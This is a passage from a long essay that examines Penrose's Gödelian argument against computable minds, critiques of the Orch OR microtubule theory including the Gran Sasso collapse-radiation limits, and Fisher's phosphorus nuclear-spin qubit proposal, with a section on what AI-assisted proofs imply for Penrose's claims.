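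*Shadows* contains a second argument that avoids these objections. Chalmers was the only one of the book's nine reviewers in *Psyche* to discuss it, and Penrose restated it in 1996. A mathematician considers a system F and reasons as follows. Suppose I am F, meaning F captures every method of proof open to me. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement "I am F". So G(F′) is true, and F′ cannot prove it. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, and F′ should prove anything I can derive from that supposition. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

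The mathematician only needs to be confident that human methods of proof are sound, and doesn't have to identify or check F. Chalmers thinks this confidence is the real source of the contradiction, and he gives a proof that he credits largely to Daryl McCullough, another of the reviewers.

For any reasoner that can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and know what it believes, there is a sentence S that is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe S. If the reasoner believed S, it would believe both that it believes S and that it doesn't, so it would be inconsistent. The reasoner can follow this proof, so it knows that if it is consistent, it does not believe S, and S is therefore true. If it is also certain that it is consistent, it concludes that S is true. It then believes S, which makes it inconsistent.

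This proof does not depend on the reasoner being a computer, so a mind that ran on uncomputable physics would reach the same contradiction. Chalmers concludes that we may well be sound, but that we cannot know it with the certainty Penrose needs.

Penrose replied that the contradiction disappears if the reasoner may only assert statements of the form "this program never halts". The sentence S, which caused the contradiction, does not have this form, so the reasoner never has to assert it. Penrose imagines a reasoner that asserts every true statement of this form and no false ones, while privately reflecting that it is always right. No computer could be such a reasoner, but the idea of one is consistent.

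This shows that an uncomputable mind could consistently trust itself, but not that human minds are like that. People might instead be computable reasoners who have good grounds for trusting their methods but aren't certain of them, which would feel much the same from the inside.

Logicians have since tried to formalize Penrose's second argument. Shapiro's *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument* finds that it seems to use notions of truth and knowability that apply to every sentence, which would make its premises inconsistent. Restricting these notions in the usual ways either breaks the reasoning or adds further presuppositions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version. It constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but finds the resulting argument implausible because it depends on a pathological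 feature of the theory.

### Mistakes, and the ideal mathematician

McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, objected that real mathematicians make mistakes, so there may be no sound formal system that describes them. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes. His argument is about what they could establish in principle, given enough time and care. He asks how purely computational beings could get ever closer to an ideal that lies beyond computation.

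A very simple program can do something like this. Given a computation, it outputs "no", meaning the computation will never halt, and then starts running it. If the computation halts, the program changes its answer to "yes". Its answer to each question is eventually right and stays right, even though no program can solve the halting problem. But the program can't determine when an answer is final. Mathematicians are arguably in the same position, since they have sometimes trusted a proof for years before someone found the error.

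Penrose admits that it may seem "not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be computational even if their ideal isn't. This matters for emulation because an upload would copy an actual person, with a limited memory and a finite life. Feferman adds that most everyday mathematics fits fairly weak formal systems, and that all the mathematics used in science apparently needs nothing stronger, in the relevant sense, than ordinary arithmetic. So the ability in dispute would rarely show in a mathematician's work, let alone anyone else's.

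Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, questioned whether we can learn anything about physical law from mathematicians' behaviour. A person produces only a finite amount of speech and writing in a lifetime, so some program could produce all of it. Penrose replied that by this reasoning no observation could support a physical theory, since a big enough table can match any finite data. A table of answers to every possible conversation would also be exponentially larger than a brain, and someone would have to fill in the right answers. Penrose is right about tables, but an emulation works out its answers from a model of the neurons, and his reply gives no reason to think that such a program would fail.

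### What remains if the argument fails

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole-number solutions to equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human proof could ever settle them. This either-or statement would still hold if Penrose's argument failed. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, makes the question precise by comparing everything an idealised human mind could prove with everything an idealised machine could. In the second part of that work, Koellner proves the either-or statement within a formal theory of truth and provability, but the proof doesn't establish which alternative is true. If the mind were computable, some mathematical truths would be permanently out of its reach.

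Even if Penrose's argument fails, it doesn't follow that the mind is computable. Feferman found computational models of the mind extremely implausible, but said Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that view.

### From uncomputable thought to unknown physics

Penrose goes further than Lucas by arguing that mathematicians are physical objects, so if their behaviour is uncomputable, some physical law must be too. Known physics has no obvious candidate for such a law, since the possible exceptions to computability are contrived and the results of quantum measurements are random.

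He therefore looks for the uncomputable element in a future theory of measurement, in which gravity makes superpositions collapse. The element would lie mainly in which outcome the collapse produces, and less in when it happens. Other physicists have proposed similar theories in which the outcome is random, but a computer could imitate that, so Penrose's theory has to differ from theirs on this point. He calls his reasons for expecting uncomputability there "far from conclusive", and in 1996 he acknowledged that the theory had yet to be discovered.

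Penrose accepts that no experiment could directly show that a process is uncomputable. He compares the question to whether the world is deterministic. Physicists called Newton's world deterministic because Newton's equations are deterministic and had passed other tests. He expects physicists to come to believe the new theory in the same way.

Turing also described oracle machines, hypothetical computers that can look up whether any ordinary program halts. Gödel's reasoning applies to these too, and to machines that can look up whether oracle machines halt, and so on without end. Penrose accepts that the missing physics would have to lie beyond all of them. It seems more likely that, as Chalmers argues, the fault is in the assumption that mathematicians can be certain of their own soundness, because the argument relies on that assumption to rule out every machine in the series.

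### What AI mathematics shows

Penrose also made empirical claims about what computers could do. In *Shadows* he invented a conversation with a robot mathematician, and in 1996 he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could talk so easily and intelligently. He expected sensitive enough questioning to eventually expose a computer that had no real understanding. He also saw no good reason to expect bottom-up methods, such as training neural networks, to produce human mathematical ability. Feferman, though a critic, agreed that understanding was the part of mathematical thought that "machines cannot share with us".

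These expectations have fared badly. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

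Alpöge is an expert and guided the work for months, so the proof alone doesn't show what a machine can do unaided. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted it with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Anthropic also says that in an earlier attempt, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new related result nobody had asked for.

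Penrose's argument for uncomputable physics starts from the premise that understanding lets people establish truths that a computation can't. If a machine without understanding can establish the same truths, then that premise is false, because understanding makes no difference to what a mathematician can prove. A defender of Penrose could say that Claude found a proof without understanding it, since so far there is only the code and, as Torres says, the checks don't explain the proof. But that objection doesn't help Penrose, because his argument is about which truths people can establish.

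The proof does not change Penrose's formal argument. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that a certain program never halts, which is the kind of statement Penrose has in mind. There are truths that Lean, as a formal system, cannot prove, but the proof shows that the hypothesis is not one of them, and Gödel's theorem never implied that it was. A machine could prove every theorem that humans have ever proved without contradicting Penrose's conclusion about knowably sound algorithms.

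Checking the proof illustrates what is still in dispute. By 2026 AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers, so Joachim Breitner wrote one that comes with a proof of its own reliability (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities describe that guarantee as "relative to set theory", so it is only as reliable as set theory. If set theory is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, but mathematicians trust it anyway. Penrose would count that trust as insight into a truth the system cannot prove, while Chalmers's argument suggests that it is a well-supported belief that falls short of certainty.

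Claude is also an example of the kind of system Chalmers described. Anthropic can inspect the file of numbers that makes up its program, but nobody can tell from the file which mathematical claims Claude will get right. Claude makes mistakes, so it is not the perfectly sound algorithm of Penrose's argument. But it shows that a computer can do deep mathematics even if neither its makers nor the computer itself can guarantee that its reasoning is sound.

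As a fallback, the 2008 Oxford roadmap assumed that any uncomputable part of the brain has no effect on behaviour. On Penrose's theory that assumption is false, because the uncomputable selection among alternatives would change the strength of synapses across thousands of neurons. The assumption could still hold in practice if the selections looked random to any observer, since a random number generator could then replace them. Penrose expected the difference made by the uncomputable process to be obvious in ordinary conversation. Classical computers now hold such conversations and prove famous theorems, so any effect of an uncomputable process on what people say and do must be much harder to detect than he thought.

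## The Penrose-Hameroff theory of collapse in microtubules

Orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, is the theory that conscious experience arises when gravity makes quantum superpositions collapse inside the brain's microtubules. Penrose had argued that the brain must use an uncomputable process of this kind, but he didn't know where in a cell it could happen. Hameroff, who had long thought that microtubules process information, began working with him in the early 1990s. They reviewed the theory and answered its critics in *Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014).

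### Penrose's rule for collapse

Standard quantum mechanics has two rules for how a system changes. Between measurements, its state evolves smoothly and predictably, even when it is a superposition of several alternatives. A measurement makes the state jump at random to one of them. Physicists disagree about what counts as a measurement, because instruments are made of atoms that should also follow the first rule. In theories of objective reduction, the jump is a real physical event that needs no observer.

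Penrose's version starts from general relativity, in which mass curves space and time. An object in a superposition of two places would produce two different curvatures at once. Penrose argues that time has no consistent definition across the two, which makes the superposition unstable. On average it lasts for

τ ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. To find E, subtract one of the two mass distributions from the other and calculate the gravitational self-energy of the difference. If the alternatives are the same rigid object in two positions, E is the energy needed to pull one copy away from the other against their mutual gravity, starting from complete overlap. The physicist Lajos Diósi had reached a similar formula by another route, so it carries both names.

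The time τ is an average, like the half-life of a radioactive atom. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, an early account of the theory, Hameroff (1998) estimated that an isolated atom would stay in superposition for a million years and a one-kilogram cat for 10⁻³⁷ seconds.

In ordinary matter, a superposition soon becomes entangled with its surroundings. The displaced mass of the surroundings then adds to E, which makes the collapse happen sooner, and the outcome looks random because the surroundings are disordered. Penrose's uncomputable selection could affect the brain only if a superposition stayed isolated until its own mass made it collapse. Published estimates of how long that isolation lasts differ by many powers of ten, as a later section explains.

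### What happens in the neuron

The wall of a microtubule usually has 13 columns of tubulin, and Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a neuron contains about a billion tubulins. In the 1980s Hameroff and colleagues modelled tubulins as classical switches that respond to their neighbours (claim 2). If each one switched ten million times a second, a single neuron would perform 10¹⁶ operations a second, which equals a common estimate for the whole brain based on synapses alone. Hameroff came to think that extra classical computation would still not explain consciousness, and he added Penrose's collapse.

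In Orch OR, a neuron's incoming signals set the states of tubulins in its cell body and in its dendrites, the branches that collect input. The signals reach the tubulins through proteins attached to the microtubules and enzymes activated by calcium. The tubulins then enter a shared superposition, which evolves as a quantum computation until enough mass is involved for it to collapse. The collapse is a moment of experience, and it leaves the tubulins in one definite arrangement. That arrangement influences whether the cell fires and also affects learning, for example by steering the motor proteins that carry supplies to synapses. The cycle repeats, perhaps 40 times a second. "Orchestrated" refers to how the inputs and attached proteins organise the superposition's content.

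Hameroff and Penrose apply this to the drawing that can look like either a vase or two faces. They propose that microtubules hold both readings in superposition before the viewer is conscious of either, and that the collapse selects one. This reverses an older idea in physics, that an observer's consciousness causes the collapse.

Penrose and Hameroff suggest that something inside the cell influences firing, citing recordings from awake animals in which the voltage needed to trigger a spike varied from one spike to the next. But the random opening of ion channels also makes this threshold vary, so the recordings are weak evidence that microtubules influence firing.

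### How the proposed qubit has changed

Hameroff's 1998 version relied on the shape of tubulin, a protein with two halves, one of which can tilt by about 30 degrees. A pair of electrons in an oily pocket inside the protein would help control the tilt. If the electrons were in a superposition of two positions, the whole protein would be in a superposition of two shapes.

By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had dropped the idea that the qubit depends on tubulin changing shape. In a review that year, they proposed that it consists of electric dipoles, which are small separations of positive and negative charge. Tubulin contains 32 ring-shaped groups of atoms with mobile electrons, and the dipoles in these rings would line up along spiral paths around the microtubule. The dipoles along a path could point one way, the other way, or both in superposition. The review also said that they favoured magnetic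 dipoles, which come from the spin of electrons and possibly of atomic nuclei. Nuclear spins can stay isolated from their surroundings for a long time.

Electrons have very little mass, which is a problem because E depends on displaced mass. For electric dipoles, Hameroff and Penrose estimate that shifting an electron by a nanometre moves a nearby carbon nucleus by a few femtometres (millionths of a nanometre), about its own width, and they use that displacement in their calculations. For magnetic dipoles, they admit that the effect on nuclei is "less clear", and they give no separate collapse time. If magnetic dipoles move nuclei less than electric dipoles do, collapse will need more tubulins or more time.

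The theory also favoured a particular arrangement of tubulins, the A-lattice, in which unlike halves of neighbouring molecules sit side by side. Studies of mouse brains found mostly the B-lattice, where like halves are neighbours except along a seam. Hameroff and Penrose reply that these microtubules have several seams, so they contain patches of A-lattice, and that a small fraction of A-lattice might be enough. This is possible, but it makes a fairly precise prediction hard to disprove.

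### How many tubulins a conscious moment needs

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in a paper that is also called *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, give a collapse time of 500 milliseconds for 10⁹ tubulins whose nuclei are displaced by their own width. From the formula,

E = ħ/τ = (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴)/0.5 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻³⁴ joules

or about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ joules for each tubulin. It is possible to check this from the nuclei. The gravitational self-energy for one displaced carbon nucleus is roughly Gm²/a, where G is the gravitational constant, m is the mass of the nucleus and a is its radius, 2.5 femtometres. That comes to about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules. A tubulin molecule weighs as much as 9,000 carbon atoms, so its total is about 10⁻⁴³ joules, within a factor of about two of the published figure.

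Brain rhythms of around 40 cycles a second often accompany conscious perception, which suggests one event every 25 milliseconds. This time is 20 times shorter, so E must be 20 times larger. If each tubulin contributes separately, that takes 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, the number Hameroff and Penrose give in 2014. They add that E might grow with the square of the mass if all the tubulins moved together, and then about 4.5 × 10⁹ would be enough.

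The number of neurons is much less certain. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose assumed that 0.1% of a neuron's billion tubulins take part, which means the event involves 20,000 neurons. Hagan and colleagues assumed 10%, but their figures imply only ten million tubulins in a neuron, so both assumptions give a million participating tubulins per neuron. Neither assumption is based on a measurement of how many tubulins are in a quantum state.

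E for a 25-millisecond event is about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, roughly a trillionth of the energy of random thermal motion in one molecule. Jack Tuszyński and colleagues asked how so little energy could influence a protein. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E sets how long the superposition lasts rather than pushing on the protein, and that the collapse then selects among states that chemistry already allows at almost the same energy. This answers the objection about energy, but the selected states must still differ enough to affect the timing of a neuron's firing.

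The 2014 review also introduced a faster version, in which a superposition combines two vibrations with slightly different frequencies, such as 10.000000 and 10.000040 million cycles a second. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that it could collapse into an ordinary oscillation at the difference between them, 40 cycles a second. The superposition might then have to last only about 10⁻⁸ seconds. But a shorter lifetime requires more mass, and they estimate that this version would need 10¹⁸ tubulins in a billion neurons. At a billion tubulins per neuron, that is every tubulin in those cells, compared with one in a thousand in the slower version.

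### Objections about switching and vibration

In 2009 Laura McKemmish and colleagues argued that tubulin cannot work as the theory requires. According to Hameroff and Penrose, part of their case was that the electrons in a benzene ring, the simplest of the ring-shaped groups, spread evenly around the ring and so cannot switch between two separate positions. Hameroff and Penrose agree about a single ring, but say the theory always relied on interactions between two or more rings.

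McKemmish and colleagues also argued that synchronised switching would use too much energy and give off too much heat, because tubulin can change shape in the required way only by splitting GTP, a molecule that supplies energy to cells. Splitting one GTP molecule releases about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. By a rough calculation, if a billion tubulins in each of 86 billion neurons did this ten million times a second, the brain would use about 40 megawatts. If only one tubulin in a thousand took part, it would still use 40 kilowatts, while a real brain runs on about 20 watts.

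Hameroff and Penrose concede the point about heat. They say that switching needs no significant change of shape, and that their earlier descriptions and illustrations were "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading". So the objection defeats the shape-based version at those switching rates but doesn't apply to the dipole versions, which need evidence that tubulin has two dipole states that last long enough to act as a qubit. Hameroff and Penrose cite measurements of electrical resonance in microtubules, which a later section examines.

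Also in 2009, Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues questioned whether microtubules could vibrate in a way that would support Orch OR. As *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* explains, the physicist Herbert Fröhlich had proposed that when the energy supplied to a protein or membrane passes a threshold, the surplus collects in the vibration with the lowest frequency instead of spreading among many, and the whole molecule oscillates together. Supporters of Orch OR hoped that this process, which resembles how a laser works, would protect quantum states from heat.

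Reimers and colleagues distinguished weak, strong and coherent forms of Fröhlich condensation. In their view, Orch OR needs the strong or coherent form, but when they simulated a microtubule as a single chain of tubulins, they found only the weak form, which is classical. Hameroff and Penrose reply that an earlier simulation treated the microtubule as a two-dimensional surface, which is closer to its real structure. In that simulation, the vibrations were strongest where other proteins are known to attach.

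The match is interesting, but it concerns where the vibrations are strong, not whether they are quantum. According to *Non-linearity, complexity, and quantization concepts in biology*, experimental evidence for Fröhlich's effect has been accumulating in several other proteins. That makes the effect more plausible in tubulin, but Orch OR would still need a form of it that preserves superpositions.

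### Spreading from one neuron to another

A single neuron could not produce a conscious moment quickly enough, because with a million participating tubulins its superposition would take about 500 seconds to collapse. The theory therefore requires entanglement across thousands of cells, which spikes and chemical synapses are unlikely to carry, for the reasons Koch and Hepp gave.

Hameroff and Penrose propose that the entanglement spreads through gap junctions, pores that join the interiors of neighbouring cells. Some brain rhythms associated with consciousness depend on these junctions. But gap junctions also pass ordinary electric current, which is enough to synchronise cells. The pores are only one or two nanometres wide, much too narrow for a microtubule, so the entanglement would have to cross via small molecules, electric fields or tunnelling.

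In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose listed tunnelling through gap junctions as untested. They also mentioned preliminary evidence that separated microtubules can become entangled without such junctions. *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, a paper meant to strengthen the theory, says that entanglement of microtubules among neurons "has yet to be proven". This is a serious gap for emulation as well as for the theory, because the size of the entangled group largely determines whether a classical computer could simulate it.

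### Microtubules in other cells

Hameroff and Penrose say that liver and skin cells, which also have microtubules, wouldn't be conscious because the microtubules in neurons' dendrites and cell bodies are unusual. Most other cells keep taking their microtubules apart and rebuilding them, especially when they divide. Neurons don't divide, and proteins cap their dendritic microtubules and keep them stable. In other cells, microtubules run outwards from near the nucleus and all face the same way, while in dendrites they are short, face both ways and form local networks, an arrangement Hameroff and Penrose consider better suited to processing information.

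These differences are real, but they don't set a cut-off for which organisms are conscious. Hameroff and Penrose note that *Actinosphaerium*, a single-celled organism, has more than a billion tubulins. If all of them were coherent, they would collapse within about half a second. The formula alone therefore doesn't rule out conscious microbes, and *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) concludes that the theory implies consciousness in a single cell. Only the requirement that collapse be orchestrated could exclude microbes, and nobody has said how much orchestration is enough.

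Hameroff and Penrose accept part of this. In their view, every collapse anywhere involves a trace of experience, which they call proto-conscious, but without orchestration that experience has no meaning or content. *Life and experience as irreducible dimensions of nature* objects that the theory doesn't explain why a collapse should feel like anything. Hameroff and Penrose take that as a basic fact about the universe, so they assume the link between physics and experience instead of deriving it.

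### The search for radiation from collapse

The most direct test of Penrose's formula would be to put an object into a superposition and see whether it collapses in the predicted time. In 2003 Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a mirror weighing about 10⁻¹² kilograms, which should collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds, but nobody has managed it. *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues, 2021) reports that physicists had put rubidium atoms into superpositions half a metre wide, but atoms are far too light for this test. Physicists had also superposed vibrations involving 10¹⁶ carbon atoms, but these superpositions lasted only about a trillionth of a second.

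Donadi and colleagues instead looked for radiation that collapse would produce as a side effect. Diósi had turned the idea of gravitational collapse into a full equation of motion, in which collapse constantly jostles every particle at random, whether or not it is in a superposition. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so all matter should glow very faintly.

The brightness of the radiation is proportional to 1/R₀³, where R₀ is the distance over which a particle's mass is treated as smeared out. A smaller R₀ therefore means much brighter radiation. Some smearing is necessary because a point mass would have infinite self-energy, which would make every collapse instantaneous. Diósi left R₀ to be fixed by experiment. In Penrose's approach, R₀ is the natural spread in a nucleus's position, which is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres in cold germanium.

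The team placed a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks nearly all cosmic rays, and collected data for about 62 days. They counted 576 events in the relevant energy range, compared with the 506 predicted by their simulation of known radioactivity. Penrose's value of R₀ would have added about 144,000 events by their formula. To fit the data, R₀ must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eleven times his value.

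Two later experiments raised the limit. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, convert all three results to the same convention.

| Experiment | Detector material | Lower limit on R₀ (10⁻¹⁰ metres, 95% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium | 0.54 |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022, corrected 2023 | Germanium | 0.87 |
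| XENONnT, 2026 | Liquid xenon | 4.5 |

In 2021 Donadi and colleagues wrote that Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation, is ruled out". Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and two others from the Gran Sasso team, now describe the result more narrowly, as excluding Diósi's equation combined with Penrose's value of R₀. Diósi's equation with a larger R₀ is not excluded, and versions in which the jostling is weaker at high frequencies may not be either. They write that Penrose's formula for the lifetime of a superposition "was not tested at all".

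### What the result means for Orch OR

In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani, working with Diósi, Curceanu and others, applied the Gran Sasso limit to Orch OR. Hameroff and Penrose had calculated E as if each nucleus's mass were concentrated within 2.5 femtometres. If R₀ is at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the mass is spread over a distance more than 20,000 times larger. Two copies only a few femtometres apart then overlap almost completely, and E falls by a factor of about 20,000³, or roughly 10¹³.

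Collapse in 25 milliseconds would then require about 4 × 10²³ tubulins in 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons, according to McQueen's *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?* (2023). That is several million times as many neurons as a brain has. Even if every tubulin in the brain took part, there would be too few by a factor of nearly 5,000. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reported that Derakhshani and colleagues called Orch OR "highly implausible" when based on the simplest collapse model. They did not rule out that a modified model could rescue it, according to the Wigner Research Centre for Physics, the Hungarian institute where Diósi works.

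McQueen, a philosopher, accepts the calculation but points out that it refutes a version nobody had defended. Penrose has never adopted Diósi's equation. Collapse is gradual and shakes particles in Diósi's theory, but in Penrose's it is instantaneous and works backwards in time. Once a particle's position is settled, it has been roughly there all along, so it isn't jerked and gives off no radiation.

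In Musser's 2020 *Science* article, *One of quantum physics' greatest paradoxes may have lost its leading explanation*, Penrose praised the Gran Sasso experiment but thought it wasn't really possible to test his version. He said he had never been comfortable with the random swerves in Diósi's theory because they might make the universe gain or lose energy. In 2022, Quanta Magazine's *Experiments Spell Doom for Decades-Old Explanation of Quantum Weirdness* reported that he was working on a version with no spontaneous radiation.

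This way of avoiding the result is legitimate, because Penrose didn't invent his dislike of the swerves to deal with it. But he has no exact equations for backward-acting collapse, which Derakhshani and colleagues count as a weakness of Orch OR. McQueen thinks it is reasonable to wait for better concepts, because the collapse theories with exact equations have their own problems, including conflict with relativity.

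Orch OR also has a problem that doesn't depend on radiation. The tubulin calculation treats each nucleus as a sphere with a radius of 2.5 femtometres, but Penrose's own approach uses the spread in the nucleus's position. Hameroff and Penrose acknowledged in 2014 that this spread was very uncertain for microtubules. Even if it were as small as in cold germanium, it would be about 2,000 times that radius. By the same cube rule, a 25-millisecond collapse would then need roughly 2 × 10²⁰ tubulins, about twice as many as the whole brain contains. Nuclei in a warm protein probably spread more widely, which would raise the number further.

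If tubulin's nuclei moved farther than their own spread, as they might in the old version based on changes of shape, about 4 × 10¹³ tubulins would be enough, or 40 million neurons with a million tubulins each. But changes of shape produce heat, which led Hameroff and Penrose to abandon them. Supporters would need to find a state of tubulin that displaces more mass without using much energy.

Penrose's formula can still be tested directly, despite his doubts about testing his version. If a mirror like the one he helped propose stayed in superposition for much longer than predicted, the formula would be wrong, whether or not collapse emits radiation. If the superposition collapsed when predicted, and the experimenters could rule out ordinary decoherence, that would be strong evidence that gravity causes collapse, but it would not show that the collapse is uncomputable or that it happens in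 microtubules.

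## The proposal that nuclear spins carry quantum information in the brain

Claim 3, that the brain gains from real quantum computation, doesn't need Penrose's new physics. The physicist Matthew Fisher gave the most detailed version of the claim in *Quantum Cognition* (2015), which proposes that the nuclei of phosphorus atoms act as qubits in the brain. Fisher listed what a quantum processor in wet tissue would need, such as a long-lived qubit, a way to entangle qubits and a way for them to influence neurons, then searched ordinary biochemistry for parts that could do each job. Every step relies on standard quantum mechanics, so chemists can test the steps one at a time.

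### Why phosphorus

Many atomic nuclei have spin and act as tiny magnets, as electrons do. A phosphorus nucleus is about 1,600 times weaker as a magnet than an electron, so its surroundings disturb it much less. Flipping its spin also moves no electric charge. A superposition of two spin directions therefore doesn't push nearby ions and water molecules into two different arrangements, the effect that quickly ruins superpositions of moving charges.

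How long a nucleus keeps its quantum state also depends on its spin. A nucleus with spin greater than ½ usually has a slightly lopsided charge, so the fluctuating electric fields in a liquid can twist it. A nucleus with spin ½ responds only to magnetic fields. Fisher cites two isotopes of lithium dissolved in water. Lithium-7, with spin 3/2, keeps its quantum state for about 10 seconds, while lithium-6, which has spin 1 but a charge that is barely lopsided, can keep its state for five minutes. Among the common elements and ions of biochemistry, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-½ nuclei, and Fisher settled on phosphorus.

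Most phosphorus in cells is in phosphate, where four oxygen atoms surround it. Fisher estimates that the nuclear spin in free phosphate decoheres in about 1 second, because a hydrogen nucleus attaches to the phosphate and disturbs the spin. Phosphate diffuses across a cell in about a hundredth of a second, so the spin lasts long enough for transport but not for memory.

For memory, Fisher proposes the Posner molecule, a cluster about a nanometre wide with the formula Ca₉(PO₄)₆. Eight calcium ions sit at the corners of a cube and a ninth at its centre, with a phosphate on each face. Nearly all natural calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so the main magnetic disturbance Fisher considers comes from hydrogen in the surrounding water. It would turn a phosphorus spin about 10³ times a second if the molecule stood still. But the molecule tumbles about 10¹¹ times a second, so the disturbance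 keeps changing direction and mostly cancels. The leftover drift gives a decoherence time of

t ≈ f_rot/f_dip² = 10¹¹/(10³)² = 10⁵ seconds

or about a day. A later paper by Fisher and colleagues raised the estimate to 21 days.

### From an enzyme to a neuron

The chain begins with pyrophosphate, two phosphates joined together, which cells produce when they break down ATP. The enzyme pyrophosphatase splits it. Fisher argues that the enzyme releases the two phosphates with their phosphorus spins in the singlet state, the same entangled state in which the electrons in a bird's compass start.

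His argument depends on the two nuclei being identical. Quantum mechanics requires their joint state to change sign when they trade places, and this ties the spins to how the molecule rotates. In the enzyme's pocket, pyrophosphate has to make a quarter turn, clockwise or anticlockwise, before magnesium ions can pull it apart. The two routes reinforce each other for a singlet but cancel for a triplet, so a triplet can't make the turn and stays intact. If the pocket isn't perfectly symmetrical, some triplets do split.

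The released phosphates then combine with calcium outside the cell to form Posner molecules. If the two phosphates in a pair end up in different Posner molecules, those molecules are entangled.

Next, the molecules have to enter neurons. After a neuron releases the neurotransmitter glutamate, it pulls the empty packet of membrane back in, along with some of the surrounding fluid and any Posner molecules in it. The packet turns acidic, which dissolves the Posner molecules. A protein called VGLUT would then carry the phosphates into the cell, where they would form new Posner molecules. This step looks fragile because the phosphates temporarily lose the protection of the Posner molecules, and by Fisher's figure their spins then stay coherent for about a second.

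Inside the neuron, two Posner molecules may bind. Fisher sorts the spin states of a Posner molecule into three classes, labelled −1, 0 and 1, according to how the state changes when the molecule makes a third of a turn. Two molecules can bind only if their labels add up to zero. A bound pair stops spinning, dissolves more easily and releases its 18 calcium ions. Calcium triggers the release of more glutamate, which makes the next neuron more likely to fire. One open calcium channel typically admits several hundred ions in a millisecond, so many pairs would probably have to dissolve at about the same time to have this effect.

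Entanglement would link what happens in different neurons. Suppose molecules A and B are in one neuron and their entangled partners, A′ and B′, are in another. Suppose also that all three labels are equally likely and that partners always have opposite labels. A and B can bind when their labels add up to zero, as they do in three of the nine possible combinations. In those three, the labels of A′ and B′ also add up to zero. If both pairs meet, the chance that both bind is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/9 if the labels were independent.

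### The evidence for each link

Fisher himself calls this "an intricate story". The table sets out how much of it experiments have confirmed.

| Link in the chain | What experiments show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An enzyme releases entangled phosphates | The enzyme splits pyrophosphate | Any sign that the products are entangled |
| Phosphates form Posner molecules | Small calcium phosphate clusters form in test tubes | A clear sighting of an isolated Posner molecule, in a test tube or a brain |
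| The entanglement lasts | Singlets in related phosphorus compounds last from under half a second to tens of seconds | A measurement in Posner molecules |
| Neurons take the molecules in | VGLUT carries phosphate when frog egg cells produce it | Posner molecules inside neurons |
| Binding depends on the spins | Lithium isotopes affect calcium phosphate differently, an indirect hint | A direct test |
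| Released calcium links the firing of separate neurons | Calcium triggers neurotransmitter release | Calcium from dissolving Posner molecules, and any linked firing |

Recent work has not strengthened the first two links much. *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (Gassab, Adams and colleagues, 2026) cites realistic models of the spins in which splitting pyrophosphate is an inefficient way to create and keep entanglement, and it puts the whole hypothesis in its most speculative category. *Hyperpolarized NMR Combined with Quantum Mechanical Simulations Reveal Atomistic Structures* (Pötzl, Turhan and colleagues, 2025) notes that a sensitive form of magnetic resonance can now detect the clusters at a very early stage, but that their structure is still hard to resolve. The study combined the measurements with simulations to fill in the details.

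### How long the entanglement would last

Fisher based his estimate of a day on disturbances from outside the molecule. Player and Hore (2018), in *Posner qubits*, pointed out that the six phosphorus nuclei inside it disturb one another much more strongly. They modelled two Posner molecules that share one entangled pair of nuclei and calculated that the entanglement could last at most 37 minutes, though they suspected a few seconds was more likely. Anything that slows the molecules' tumbling, such as thicker fluid or contact with a protein, shortens the lifetime. Dissolved oxygen is magnetic and would also disturb the spins, and a molecule might swap one of its phosphates for another from the solution.

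The pair stays usefully entangled for much less than 37 minutes, because the nuclei in each molecule also interact through the electrons between them, which spreads the original entanglement over all twelve nuclei. In the model, the chance of finding the first pair in the singlet state fell within a second from 100% to 25%, the value for random spins. It only occasionally rose above the 50% needed for entanglement. Player and Hore allow that larger groups of nuclei might stay entangled throughout. Whether that would be enough for Fisher's proposal depends on exactly how binding responds to the spins.

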